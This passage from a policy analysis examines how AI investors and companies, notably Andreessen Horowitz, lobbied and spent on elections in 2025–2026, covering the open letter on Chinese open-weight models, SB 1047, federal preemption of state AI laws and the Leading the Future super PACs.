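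Of the 25 names, 14 are Nvidia, one of the three venture firms, or an organisation that one of these four funded or founded. The venture firms, six companies they have funded and the lobby group that two of them launched make up ten. Andreessen Horowitz alone accounts for seven of those, counting itself and the lobby group. The other four are Nvidia, a corporate investor, and three companies it has backed that the venture firms have not: Hugging Face, Perplexity and Reflection. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) put Nvidia's investment in Reflection at about $800 million. The true number of connected names could be higher than 14, because private companies don't have to publish their shareholders.

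None of this shows that an investor told a company to sign. Venture firms usually own minority stakes, and most of these companies have their own reasons to sign. Arcee AI, Mistral and Reflection sell services around open-weight models, and Replit builds on other companies' models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Replit's president, Michele Catasta, said Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Mariana Minerals is an exception, since a mining company has no obvious stake in who may publish an AI model. Its investor is the most likely link to the letter, but this is an inference.

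Andreessen Horowitz joined its companies in making the argument. Two days after the letter, the firm posted a podcast episode, *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), in which its co-founder defended open models as essential to security and competition.

The much longer August list includes more investors, such as General Catalyst, Unusual Ventures and 1789 Capital. Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed, which have large stakes in Anthropic, did not sign. Their holdings would predict this, but it is weak evidence because hundreds of other venture firms did not sign either. General Catalyst's signature is evidence against the prediction, since it has invested in Anthropic, though it has also invested in Mistral.

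### Signatories with interests on both sides

Most companies' positions on open weights were predictable from how they make money, as Axios observed when the letter came out, but several of the largest signatories don't fit the pattern neatly.

OpenAI signed within two days, although it earns its money from closed models and had spent the previous weeks warning about Chinese models. An OpenAI executive spoke of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI plan before joining OpenAI, wrote that instead of a ban, he expected the government to impose "large amounts of regulatory risk" on users of Chinese models by having every agency issue discouraging guidance. Weber and Renbarger read this as a wish as much as a forecast, and CEPA, a think tank,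 said Ball advocated it.

OpenAI had several plausible reasons to sign the letter. Signing carried little risk, since the letter contained no requests specific to Chinese models and OpenAI has an open-weight model of its own. Forlini suggests that the company may also fear a government that decides which models anyone may sell. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and in the same month the administration effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market. OpenAI therefore has reason to oppose a precedent for bans, even one aimed at its competitors.

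OpenAI worded its public statements carefully enough that they could support either side. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, a spokesperson said that Chinese advances were not an argument against openness but showed the need for a national framework, which the company had not spelled out. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* described its chief executive, Sam Altman, as "trying to occupy both sides of the divide". A company's signature therefore doesn't reliably show what it asks for in private meetings.

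Google also sells mostly closed models and signed that weekend, but it rents out computing power, which customers need for open models too, and publishes some open-weight models. Google and Amazon, another signatory, both own large stakes in Anthropic. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz helped finance OpenAI's latest round. All five signed a letter that threatened the pricing power of an AI lab they partly own. For Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the likely explanation is that their cloud businesses earn more from wide use of AI than their stakes in the labs would lose from lower model prices. They may also have judged that restrictions were unlikely to help the labs.

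### The charge against Anthropic's investors

Supporters of open weights accused the closed labs and their shareholders of seeking protection from competition. Parker Conrad, chief executive of the business software company Rippling, wrote that "politically-connected growth investors are mobilizing to protect their bag in Anthropic". Growth investors buy into late-stage companies, whose shares are already expensive, and "bag" is slang for a holding. David Sacks, a venture investor who advises the White House, said that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

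These investors have a real motive, but there is much less evidence that they acted on it. Conrad's post names no investor. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that the leading labs "or their allies" had come forward every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. Those allies could include investors, think tanks or former officials.

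Amodei's denial and the *Times* report can both be true. Anthropic openly asks for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, both of which would restrict Chinese developers without banning any model. The anonymous claim about repeated requests for a ban conflicts with the denial, unless those requests came from OpenAI or from allies that Anthropic did not direct. The *Times* also has an interest in the matter, since it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement.

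The critics stood to gain from cheap models too. Rippling sells software with AI features to other businesses, so lower model prices would reduce its costs. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture investor and another prominent critic of the closed labs, has a more direct interest. He said in October 2025 that his software company, 8090, had moved much of its work to Kimi K2, Moonshot's earlier model, because it was faster and far cheaper than the American alternatives. The model ran on hardware from Groq, a chip company that Palihapitiya's firm had backed early and that later signed the open letter. Having a financial interest does not make either his argument or Amodei's wrong.

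### What the government did

In July, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to The Decoder's summary. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

In early August, the White House finished a voluntary framework under which developers submit advanced closed models for government review before release. The framework explicitly left open models unrestricted after release, Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

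In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American AI developers. It named Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and said they had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The advisory supports Kratsios's accusation in general, but a total for six companies over two years cannot show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Fable.

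Zhou, writing on 15 October, found that the administration had put no company on the Entity List over distillation and had not restricted commercial use of Chinese models. Congress was considering narrower limits. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, including Moonshot, or models substantially derived from those. Neither bill was law yet.

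The toughest measure came on 16 November, when the Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of restricted American chips in data centres abroad. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that the rule and new defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The rule may reduce the supply of good Chinese models, but it doesn't stop Americans from using existing ones.

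Four days later, the two House committees published their report on American companies' use of Chinese models. It makes 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The comparison is imperfect. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, and Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. A downloaded model also keeps working if Beijing cuts off later versions, though companies that rely on regular upgrades would still suffer.

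The table compares what each side of the July argument asked for with what had happened by early December.

| Measure | Signatories of the open letter | Amodei | Federal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use of open-weight models | Against | Against | None |
| Action on distillation | Narrow rules against unlawful copying | Crackdown on large-scale operations | Joint advisory in September |
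| Tighter chip controls on China | Not mentioned | For | Remote-access rule in November |
| Safety tests before release | No mandate proposed | Mandatory for all capable models | Voluntary, closed models only |
| Help for American open-weight models | For | Not among his three measures | Stated aim; House committees want a programme |

Companies that use Chinese models kept their access, and Anthropic got much of what it asked for on chips. Ball's forecast has been fairly accurate. There is no general ban, but a company that sells to the government now has reason to worry that Congress will bar its product for containing a Chinese model. Zhou expects such companies to use these models less as a result.

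### Why no ban came

The *Times* credits the industry with the administration's retreat. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two closed labs would persuade the White House, and they built a counter-argument through private messages, phone calls and video conferences. The timing fits, since talk of a ban peaked around 20 July and had faded by early August. In this account, large operating companies, which are corporate investors, played the main role, and venture firms appear mostly as signatories. However, a White House official told reporters in July that a blanket ban had never been seriously discussed. Neither account is neutral, since lobbyists like to take credit for policy changes and officials prefer to deny that they gave way.

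Relations with Beijing are another possible explanation. The two governments had agreed on "constructive strategic stability" at a summit in May, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Asia Times reported that President Xi Jinping was due in Washington on 24 September, with AI high on the agenda. Industry officials told the *Times* that they expected no hard measures before the visit. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was also telling diplomats to play down talk of an "AI kill switch" against foreign models, Weber and Renbarger reported.

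If the visit had been the only obstacle, a ban should have become more likely after September. The November chip rule suggests the administration was by then willing to hurt Chinese developers directly, but it still did not restrict American use of their models. Diplomacy explains the lack of a ban better in the summer than in the autumn, when domestic reasons probably mattered more. But Trump may still have weighed relations with Xi after the visit, and a chip rule may offend Beijing less than a public ban on China's best-known AI companies.

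The simplest domestic reason is that American companies had no good substitute. The House committees, which are hostile to Chinese models, found that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative at a comparable price and performance. Officials had also rejected similar restrictions in 2025, a year before the letters, so the administration might well have left the models alone without a campaign. Heavy use of Chinese models gave companies a reason to lobby and officials a reason to hesitate. The published accounts do not identify any official who changed their mind because of the lobbying.

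## Lobbying against AI laws in California and Washington

The open letter of July 2026 was part of a public campaign that lasted a few weeks, but most lobbying is less public and goes on for years. Andreessen Horowitz first registered to lobby the federal government in 2023, initially on cryptocurrency and defence purchasing. It has since opposed AI bills in several states and asked Congress and the White House to override state AI laws altogether.

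### How lobbyists help officials who already agree with them

A venture firm can employ its own lobbyists, hire outside lobbying firms, or work through a trade association such as the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). An association has to stick to causes its members share, which is hard when some members have invested in Anthropic and others in startups that depend on cheap open models. A firm with strong views therefore has reason to lobby for itself.

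Lobbyists explain how a rule would affect companies, suggest wording for bills, count votes and report what other offices are planning. Legislators need this help because they have few staff. A member of the US House of Representatives can employ at most 18 permanent staff to cover every subject.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) tries to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if they aimed to buy votes or change minds. The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists usually aim to help allies do more of what they already want to do. Shaping a bill takes work, and legislators have limited time and care about several issues at once. A lobbyist specialises in a few issues and can do some of that work for free.

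Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a week and always spends a fifth of it on AI. A lobbyist gives the office material that would have taken its staff ten hours to prepare. The office now has the equivalent of 110 hours and spends 22 of them on AI. The material adds only two hours of work on AI, because the staff spend the other eight on other issues. In an office that spends three fifths of its time on AI, the same material would add six hours, so a stronger ally is a better use of the lobbyist's time.

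Lobbyists do better with help that an office can use only by working on the issue itself, which Hall and Deardorff compare to a matching grant. If the lobbyist supplies half an hour of work for every hour that staff spend on an AI bill, an office that still spends 20 hours gets 30 hours of work done. The lobbyist again gives ten hours, but this time all ten go to the bill.

The theory predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially committee chairs and party leaders, and leave opponents alone. It also predicts that public-interest groups with no campaign money can get access by supplying good research. This influence is hard to detect because nobody's vote changes. In a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argues that because only some causes come with this kind of help, legislators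 drift towards the parts of their agenda that wealthy interests also support, even if nobody takes a bribe.

### What Andreessen Horowitz spends

The firm's reported spending on federal lobbying nearly doubled in 2024 and again in 2025. The figures below for 2023, 2024 and the first half of 2025 come from TechCrunch's *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*, and those for two other venture firms come from The American Bazaar.

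| Period | Organisation | Reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Andreessen Horowitz | $950,000 |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz | $1.8 million |
| First half of 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | $1.49 million |
| First half of 2025 | NVCA | $1.40 million |
| First half of 2025 | General Catalyst | $500,000 |
| First half of 2025 | Sequoia | $120,000 |
| All of 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | $3.53 million |
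| First quarter of 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz | $660,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | $1 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | $1.6 million |

In early 2025, one firm spent more on lobbying than the venture industry's trade body. In the second half of that year it spent about $2 million, its highest half-year total to that point, while Congress and the White House were considering whether to override state AI laws. In early 2026, its quarterly spending was 25% below the 2025 average.

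The size of Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying budget doesn't explain any unusual influence the firm may have, because the largest technology companies spend much more. Meta, Amazon and Google each spent more in the third quarter of 2025 alone than Andreessen Horowitz did all year, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). AI developers have also overtaken the firm. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026. More than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all those registered federally, worked on AI issues in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*.

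### What the filings leave out

An organisation with its own lobbyists reports one quarterly total for all subjects, so nobody outside Andreessen Horowitz can tell how much of the $3.53 million went on AI and how much on cryptocurrency, defence or health. The total also includes fees to outside lobbying firms, which file their own reports. The Revolving Door Project lists $385,000 in such fees for the first quarter of 2026. Adding them to Andreessen Horowitz's $660,000 would probably count the same money twice.

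The outside firm Raab Government Strategies names Andreessen Horowitz as its client in its *Lobbying Registration* (2026) and lists a cryptocurrency bill as the subject of its lobbying. It reports that its lobbyist, K. Scott Raab, was once deputy chief of staff for policy to Senator Mitch McConnell, because lobbyists must list government posts they held in the previous 20 years. But the form has no space to say whether the client supports or opposes the bill, and the law doesn't require lobbyists to report which officials they meet or what wording they propose.

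Federal filings also omit state lobbying, advertising and election spending. People who spend less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying do not have to register, so the founder of a venture firm can call the president without appearing in any report.

### The first outside call

Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (February 2026) reported, citing current and former aides, that the firm was "regularly the first outside call" for senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides considering moves on AI. They call Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist, who worked on Capitol Hill for more than a decade, most recently as deputy staff director of the House Financial Services Committee.

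*Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026), a translated copy of the full Bloomberg story, describes the firm's access to the White House and Congress. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, often spoke to Trump by phone, according to people close to the White House. Andreessen also had a two-hour dinner with two Republican senators in late 2025 and spent most of it talking about books and podcasts on AI. McCune's team met frequently with David Sacks, who ran White House AI policy under ethics waivers.

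A former White House official told Bloomberg that the firm had a veto over virtually every AI proposal. The White House and McCune replied that only Trump decides policy. The veto claim looks exaggerated, because in June 2026 the administration effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market, a step that opponents of AI regulation are unlikely to have wanted. Fortune (2026) reported that by August the Justice Department was investigating the firm over its partners' seats on the boards of competing companies.

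Access did not guarantee agreement before Trump's return either. In a 2024 podcast quoted in Masnick's *a16z*, Andreessen and his co-founder, Ben Horowitz, complained that they could not get a meeting with President Biden, or with Gary Gensler, who then regulated cryptocurrency as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But they had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, and still regarded the administration's technology policy as a disaster for startups. From 2025 they dealt with officials who largely agreed with them. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, a lobbyist's help achieves most with such officials.

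Other companies also seek out staff. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a dozen congressional aides, some of whom worked for leaders on AI policy, took an industry-funded trip to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung.

### Manifestos, podcasts and "Little Tech"

Andreessen argued publicly against AI regulation before his firm had much of a lobbying record on it. In his June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he borrowed an old account of Prohibition in the United States, in which Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling illegal drink. Andreessen thought AI regulation had both kinds of supporters, and that the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted rules that would shield them from startups. His argument is a popular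 version of Stigler's theory of regulation, but it also applies to investors who profit when there are fewer rules.

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Andreessen published that October, went further, claiming that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented and calling them "a form of murder". It proposed no legislation, but its list of enemies included "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "existential risk", as well as regulatory capture and monopolies.

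In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) published a political programme, *The Little Tech Agenda*, which called bad government policy the main threat to startups. Later that month they endorsed Trump. The phrase "Little Tech" let their firm present its lobbying as a defence of startups at a time when many voters disliked the largest technology companies. Critics point out that the firm owns shares in OpenAI and SpaceX, and that Andreessen sits on Meta's board. According to Birnbaum and Seddiq, the firm has not lobbied for antitrust action against the biggest companies.

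Andreessen Horowitz was less willing to compromise on AI regulation than Microsoft and Amazon, which told lawmakers that they could accept some federal standards. The firm rejected any proposal with significant new duties for developers. Its chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, told Bloomberg that large companies can accept such a compromise because they have lawyers and compliance budgets that a few founders in a garage lack.

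An episode in New York casts doubt on whether the firm is concerned only with small startups. Alex Bores, a state legislator writing an AI safety bill, asked the firm how to define small developers so that he could exempt them from the strictest requirements. He says it suggested including any company with up to $50 billion a year in revenue from AI products. OpenAI, which was taking in about $24 billion a year in March 2026, would have counted as small. Bores is a political opponent of the firm, so his account may be one-sided.

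Investors also use podcasts to give friendly officials an audience. In November 2025 Andreessen and Horowitz interviewed Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, on their own show, and the episode included accusations of regulatory capture against certain AI companies. *Replay 2025* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026), which their firm posted later, includes a conversation with Sacks about the choice between federal and state regulation. Sacks was also a host of *All-In*, a podcast run by four investors. When the administration launched its AI Action Plan in July 2025, *All-In* hosted an event where Vice President JD Vance told several hundred people, "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders," according to Fortune (2025). These conversations are easier to judge than a private dinner because they are public, but officials face few hard questions from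 hosts who want the same policies.

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator set up the American Innovators Network in April 2025 to lobby on state and federal policy. In the network's launch statement, Y Combinator's policy head, Luther Lowe, objected to "six or so huge companies" dictating policy. Lowe has long campaigned against Google, so his objection is not just rhetoric. The other founding partners were Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph, three startups in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested. Bloomberg found that the network spent more than $350,000 opposing AI safety legislation in New York alone.

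### California's SB 1047

The first major test of these arguments was SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, a size that no public model had clearly reached. The bill would also have imposed duties on developers that spent over $10 million adapting such a model.

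The final version of the bill required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut down models under their control, hire outside auditors from 2026, and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It also required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. It allowed the state attorney general to sue a developer whose violation caused or imminently threatened harm.

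Andreessen Horowitz paid a California lobbying firm $129,750 in 2023 and 2024 to work against the bill, according to the Revolving Door Project. Andreessen Horowitz partners Martin Casado and Anjney Midha argued on a podcast, summarised by getAbstract, that the bill was driven by fears likening AI to nuclear weapons and could stifle open-source development. The open-source worry had some basis, since a court might have decided that publishing model weights at all was careless. Startups that built on Meta's free models could then have lost their supply of new models, even though the bill did not cover those startups directly.

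Ramaswamy also told Wiener that the size threshold would not protect startups for long, because training costs were rising and some of the firm's companies were already raising that much for training. This was true of a handful of very well-funded startups, but the typical company in the firm's portfolio buys access to models and trains nothing on that scale.

The disputed claim that developers could go to jail came from a letter that Y Combinator organised in June 2024 with more than 100 startup founders. At that point the bill required developers to certify under penalty of perjury that they had met its safety conditions. The letter warned that they could therefore go to jail simply for failing to foresee how someone might misuse their software. Wiener answered in an open letter to both investors that perjury means knowingly lying to the government, so a developer who made an honest mistake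 would not have committed a crime. He was right about the law, and the claim was misleading even then. In August he dropped the perjury clause, along with a planned state agency for frontier models, so the warning no longer applied to the bill.

Supporters also had answers to the other objections. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so it did not oblige Meta to switch off a model on somebody else's computer. The bill covered any large developer that did business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving its offices to Texas. People harmed by a product could already sue under ordinary negligence law. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, as did Elon Musk, although Andreessen Horowitz had invested in his company xAI.

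Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote that the bill would harm academic research and open development. Andreessen Horowitz had helped finance her startup, World Labs, but Li had argued for public access to AI research long before that.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in high-risk settings or made critical decisions.

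Newsom's second reason resembles the investors' view that governments should regulate the uses of AI and not its development. His first would also justify rules for small developers, which is nearly the opposite of what the investors wanted. Newsom then asked Li and two other academics to help design a better approach. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that makes the largest developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Andreessen Horowitz had paid lobbyists to oppose that bill too. The investors' side got the veto it asked for in 2024, but there were so many other opponents, including Newsom's allies in his own party, that nobody can say how much the venture firms contributed to the veto.

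### The drive to override state laws

After SB 1047, legislators in other states kept writing AI bills, and fighting each one separately is expensive. Federal preemption would block them all at once. The table lists the main attempts to enact it.

| Date | Measure | What it would do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Moratorium in the federal budget bill | Stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years in the House version | Senate struck it out, 99 to 1 |
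| December 2025 | Addition to the annual defence bill | Block state AI safety laws | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Direct agencies to sue states and put pressure on them through federal grants | In force, but state laws still stand |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, draft | Bar state laws on model development for three years and audit the largest developers | Not passed |
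| September 2026 | Senate negotiations | Override state laws, impose safety duties and let the government block unsafe models | Not passed |

The moratorium had more support than is apparent from the 99 to 1 vote. Senator Ted Cruz, its main Senate sponsor, had negotiated a shorter version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, who wanted exemptions for child safety and artists' rights. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and once it was clear that the provision would fail, Cruz and other supporters also voted to remove it. The opposition came from Democrats, Republican governors, child-safety groups and parts of Trump's movement.

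Andreessen Horowitz was closely involved in the next attempt. A senior Republican aide told Bloomberg that McCune was the first person outside government whom staff called about adding preemption to the defence bill. McCune supported the idea at once and helped coordinate Sacks, Cruz and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise. All three already favoured preemption, so his work fits the theory that lobbying is a way of helping allies. His help was not enough, however, because they still lacked the votes.

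Trump signed his executive order on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. It also directed advisers to draft a federal law that would leave state child-safety rules in place. A person close to the White House told Bloomberg that Andreessen Horowitz helped to draft the order. The order relies partly on a constitutional argument that the firm had promoted, based on the "dormant commerce clause". Under this doctrine, courts may strike down state laws that discriminate against trade between states or burden it too heavily.

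*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakens that argument. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers elsewhere had to change their practices. A state AI law that treats local and outside companies alike would have a similar defence. Only Congress can reliably override the states, which is why the firm published its own outline for a federal law the same month. The proposed law would require developers to disclose basic facts about their models, punish people who misuse AI, and place few other duties on developers. Two congressional aides said that leading Republicans used the outline as a starting point.

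By June 2026, the proposed federal preemption of state AI laws came with more requirements for developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

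The Senate talks in September involved still tougher terms. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty to design models to prevent catastrophes. Under the proposal, the government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could appeal in court. The negotiators disagreed over who would run the tests. In October, *Politico* published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating, which would also override some state laws. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December.

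OpenAI and its executives also want one national rule, and have pursued it in more than one way. A strategist at the company described state-by-state legislation as "reverse federalism", while its president, Greg Brockman, was helping fund a super PAC that wants to override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. Andreessen and Horowitz finance the same super PAC, Leading the Future. In Illinois, an affiliate of Leading the Future supported a state safety bill that the American Innovators Network criticised. One journalist, cited by the Revolving Door Project, suspected that Andreessen Horowitz was hedging its bets. If Congress won't act, a few similar state laws may be the next best outcome for companies that fear fifty different ones.

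### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption have a reasonable argument about cost. A software company usually sells the same product everywhere, so a new state law can affect even a company that has just opened. Fixed compliance costs are hardest on small companies, and they add up across states even if each state's law is sensible. Preemption would also prevent one big state from setting policy for people who cannot vote there. The federal government is better placed to test models for dangers such as biological weapons because it has the relevant classified knowledge.

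Investors also argue that slow development would help China. Andreessen said in 2023 that his conversations with policymakers went very differently once he raised the subject (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). A race with China is a good reason to avoid needless delay, but it doesn't show whether a particular audit or child-safety rule would cause much delay.

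The main objection to the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 was that it included no federal rules to replace them. Congress has been slow to regulate technology, so harms could have gone unaddressed in the meantime. This objection is weaker against the 2026 proposals, which include duties for developers. Critics say these duties are too light and that states would be unable to fix the gaps.

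The argument about small companies also depends on which state laws a federal law would override. California's SB 53 applies to the largest developers, so a startup that builds on other companies' models gains little if Congress overrides it. Colorado's 2024 law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending could affect far more small businesses. The June draft targeted state laws on developing models. On a plain reading, it would free OpenAI and Google from state safety rules but leave in place many laws on the use of AI, including some that application startups find most expensive. Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in both model developers and application startups.

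## Election spending by AI investors

Besides lobbying legislators already in office, investors can spend money on elections to influence who becomes a legislator. In August 2025, a month after the Senate dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, Andreessen Horowitz and other AI investors launched a fund to influence the 2026 midterms, which would decide every House seat and about a third of Senate seats.

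The fund is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Most of the money goes to advertisements for or against a candidate. A super PAC must report its donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

### How Fairshake set the pattern

The cryptocurrency industry developed the method in 2024 through a super PAC called Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake built up a very large fund, spent heavily against candidates who opposed its preferred rules, and gave money to allies and possible allies in both parties.

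The fund's size is public, so every candidate knows about it. It gives modest sums to friendly candidates, mostly in safe seats, as a reward for loyalty, and spends heavily on attacks against a few opponents. After seeing this, some other politicians may avoid AI policy.

Attacking one candidate could be a cheap way to influence many other politicians. Suppose an attack costs $8 million and 100 members of Congress are undecided about a bill. Attacking all of them would cost $800 million, but if a fund attacks one and the other 99 each think they could be next, it may influence 100 votes for $8 million. The threat works only while the fund can afford to repeat the attack and politicians believe the attack did harm.

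Fairshake's best-known target in 2024 was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that when Brown lost, Fairshake said he was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts". Trump won Ohio comfortably on the same day, so Brown might have lost anyway. But Fairshake's threat to other politicians depended on them believing the claim, whether or not it was true.

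The spending against Brown also lost Fairshake a donor. Ron Conway, a venture investor and major Democratic donor, had given the group $500,000. He broke with it when it bought $12 million of advertising for Brown's opponent just before Conway was due to discuss crypto legislation with the Democratic Senate leader (Moore, 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*). Andreessen Horowitz has continued to fund Fairshake, giving it another $47.5 million since the 2024 election, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Common Dreams.

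### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the AI investors' super PAC, launched in August 2025 with an announced $100 million and planned to support friendly candidates from both parties (Fortune, 2025). It wants a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. One leader, Josh Vlasto, was also a spokesman for Fairshake, and the other, Zac Moffatt, runs a Republican digital campaign firm.

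The network has separate arms for the two parties' voters. Think Big supports Democrats and American Mission supports Republicans. A third committee, Building the Future, began running advertisements for candidates who favour data centres in mid-October 2026. An affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, campaigns on issues and doesn't have to name its donors. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a database run by the writer Molly White, lists these gifts to the super PACs:

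| Donor | Role | Listed gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder, Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million, in August 2025 and February 2026 |
| Ben Horowitz | Co-founder, Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million, on the same dates |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | OpenAI's president and his wife | $25 million, in September 2025 |
| Ron Conway | Founder, SV Angel | $500,000, in October 2025 |

Joe Lonsdale, a venture investor and co-founder of Palantir, also contributed. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000 through a separate entity, because government contractors are not allowed to spend money on elections.

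The Leading the Future network has probably received less than the amounts usually quoted. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts its main donors' gifts at $125 million. But Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by the autumn, including transfers to its two main arms, and the network reported $34 million in hand. The total of about $86 million is close to the $80.8 million that Citation Needed lists as raised. The $125 million may include pledges or money for the non-profit. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) gives the network's own total as more than $140 million by April 2026, but that figure also covered affiliated groups.

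Citation Needed counts $37.6 million of campaign spending by the network in 50 races. Half supported Republicans, 28 percent supported Democrats, and the remaining $8.2 million paid for attacks on Alex Bores, a New York Democrat. The network therefore closely followed Fairshake's pattern, rewarding dozens of candidates and punishing one.

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many of those paid for by AI groups never mentioned AI. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First, the rival network that favours regulation, used the same approach. Leaving AI out makes sense if the groups' message about it is meant for politicians, who know where the money comes from.

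### Payments through Delaware companies

Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors but disclose little about whom they pay. In May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed an FEC complaint about Think Big and American Mission. It alleged in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) that each super PAC paid nearly all its money to a single company set up shortly after the super PAC was.

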